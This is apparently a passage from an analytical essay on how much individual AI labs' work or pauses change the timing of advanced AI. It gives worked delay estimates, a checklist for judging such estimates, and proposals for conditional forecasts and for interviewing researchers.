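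| Labs that stop | Total rate per year | Expected wait | Added by the latest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 5.0 years | |
| One | 0.16 | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Two | 0.12 | 8.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Three | 0.08 | 12.5 years | 4.2 years |

Stopping all three adds 7.5 years, but the first to stop adds only a sixth of that. Even this overstates a single lab's effect, because the example assumes that no rival takes over its chips or staff and that the labs learn nothing from one another.

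One commenter made a similar mistake by comparing AI development to a footrace. The commenter argued that damaging two leading labs must delay AGI, just as banning two of the three best runners must increase the expected winning time. This is true of runners because they don't get faster when a competitor is banned, but Google could speed up by renting Anthropic's chips and hiring its researchers.

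The estimated delay of 5 to 10 years may also be too high for all three labs together. They had about 74 percent of the five leading labs' computing power at the end of 2025. If the remaining labs' inputs kept tripling every year, they would reach the old total about 15 months later, even if they took over none of the three labs' chips. The rest of the delay would have to come from a collapse in investment or the loss of ideas that nobody else could supply. Investment might well collapse if the three labs stopped because something had alarmed them, but the alarm would then have caused much of the delay.

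A commenter on *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* estimates that if a company devoted half its computing power and researchers to safety for two years, at about the time AI can do all AI research, its progress would fall about a year behind. This implies a $\lambda$ close to 1, since with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, halving the input would set the company back only about 7 months. The estimate is for a single company, and the field could lose much less than a year because rivals would carry on. But they could not take over the company's chips and staff, which it would still be using.

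The same commenter guesses, with very low confidence, that replacing a token effort with a well-run year-long pause would cut the risk from around 40 percent to 20 percent. That is 1.7 percentage points per month, more than three times the highest value of $c$ in the break-even table. This rate applies to time a company spends on safety near the end, so it would overstate the harm of losing a month in 2021.

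### A checklist for new estimates

Most of the errors in these guesses would show up in answers to a few questions:

1. What did the developer do, and what happens instead? An estimate for "Anthropic" could mean its founding, its next model or the departure of everyone who works there.
2. Is the result a date for a product, a capability or transformative AI? Someone who starts from release dates has to explain how the effect carries over.
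3. Does the figure describe months already lost, or months that the developer could still save by stopping?
4. Where do the staff, chips and money go? If the answer is nowhere, the estimate is an upper limit on the developer's direct contribution.
5. What fraction of the field's progress does it imply? Divide the months by the length of the period, then compare the result with the developer's share of research. Any excess has to come from other companies, and the estimate should name them and what they did.
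6. If it goes through investment, how fast is investment growing, and does that rate belong to the same total as the extra money?
7. Which measure of capability does it use? Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's own version of the index shows about six months of progress in two.
8. Has someone divided a joint effect among several labs, or added up effects that overlap?
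9. Who made the estimate, and which answer would suit them? Employees and investors gain from a low figure, while people campaigning against a company gain from a high one.

An estimate that fails on one or more of these questions may still be useful. For example, the estimate of 3 to 5 months fails on the second and fifth, but it could be roughly right about how much earlier OpenAI released its products.

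### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters could estimate when a capability will arrive under two conditions, such as Anthropic pausing for three months and Anthropic carrying on. The difference between the two dates would include the effects of whatever led to the pause, as well as the effect of the pause itself. Suppose that in 75 percent of the futures where Anthropic pauses, a government has ordered every lab to stop, which delays the capability by 12 months. In the other 25 percent, Anthropic pauses alone, which delays it by 1 month. The forecasts would then differ by $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 1 = 9.25$ months, though Anthropic's own decision delays the capability by only 1 month. The question should therefore state why Anthropic pauses and that no government has ordered labs to stop.

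Forecasts can also address the disputed step directly. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes that Anthropic pause for three months, in a way outsiders could verify, and put all its resources into safety. It predicts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face enormous pressure to follow, because their leaders have said they would stop if others did. One commenter saw a "very low chance" of a global pause and warned that Anthropic could make such a gesture only once.

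The post gives no estimate of the delay, but a rough one follows from the chance that rivals also stop training. With the three-week lead assumed earlier, new capabilities arrive at most three weeks late if Anthropic stops alone and 13 weeks late if all the rivals stop too. The expected delay is therefore at most 3.5 weeks if the chance that they all stop is 5 percent, and at most 8 weeks if it is 50 percent. Instead of forecasting the date of AGI, forecasters could estimate how likely OpenAI and Google are to stop training within 30 days of an announcement by Anthropic.

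Those forecasts can be checked only if Anthropic pauses, but smaller events happen more often. For Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, for example, forecasters could record when they expect a rival to reach a given score if the run starts in January, and when they expect it if the run starts in March. Only the forecast for the actual start date can be tested, but after a dozen such events it would be clear whose forecasts to trust.

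### Asking researchers and opening records

Experts' guesses are more useful when everyone answers the same precise question. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which AI researchers considered a specific scenario with abundant AI labour. They estimated how much sooner 3, 10 and 30 years' worth of progress would come. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Asking about the mechanism as well as the total can show why two answers differ.

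A similar question about Anthropic might read: "Suppose Anthropic had closed on 1 January 2025, its suppliers had rented its chips to the highest bidders, and its staff had been free to work anywhere. How long would the field have taken to make the progress it made in 2025?" Interviewers could then repeat the question with half the chips going to rival labs, and again with none. They should ask the same about OpenAI and Google, since someone who thinks every lab's absence would have delayed the field by six months probably isn't considering what the other labs would do. Researchers at rival labs would be the best people to ask, because they know what their managers did after Anthropic's releases.

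Questions that ask for such estimates need careful wording. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objects to asking what fraction of work AI does, because a company with AI takes on different work. It is better to ask how much faster the staff would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. Redwood Research interpreted Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure this way. A manager at OpenAI could similarly estimate how many more researchers would have made up for losing everything OpenAI learned from Anthropic in 2025.

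Managers also forget and have reasons to slant their answers, so their companies' records would be better still. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. The same is true of one company's effect on another. The most useful records would be old release schedules, project start dates, and records of how a company allocated its chips before and after a rival's launch.

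Labs would have good reasons to keep much of this from competitors, but they could show it to the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The evaluators should choose the period, because a company would pick one that made it look good. A few old documents could answer important questions. For example, OpenAI's launch plans from October and November 2022 would show whether it meant to wait for GPT-4, and whether anyone there cited Anthropic as a reason not to wait.
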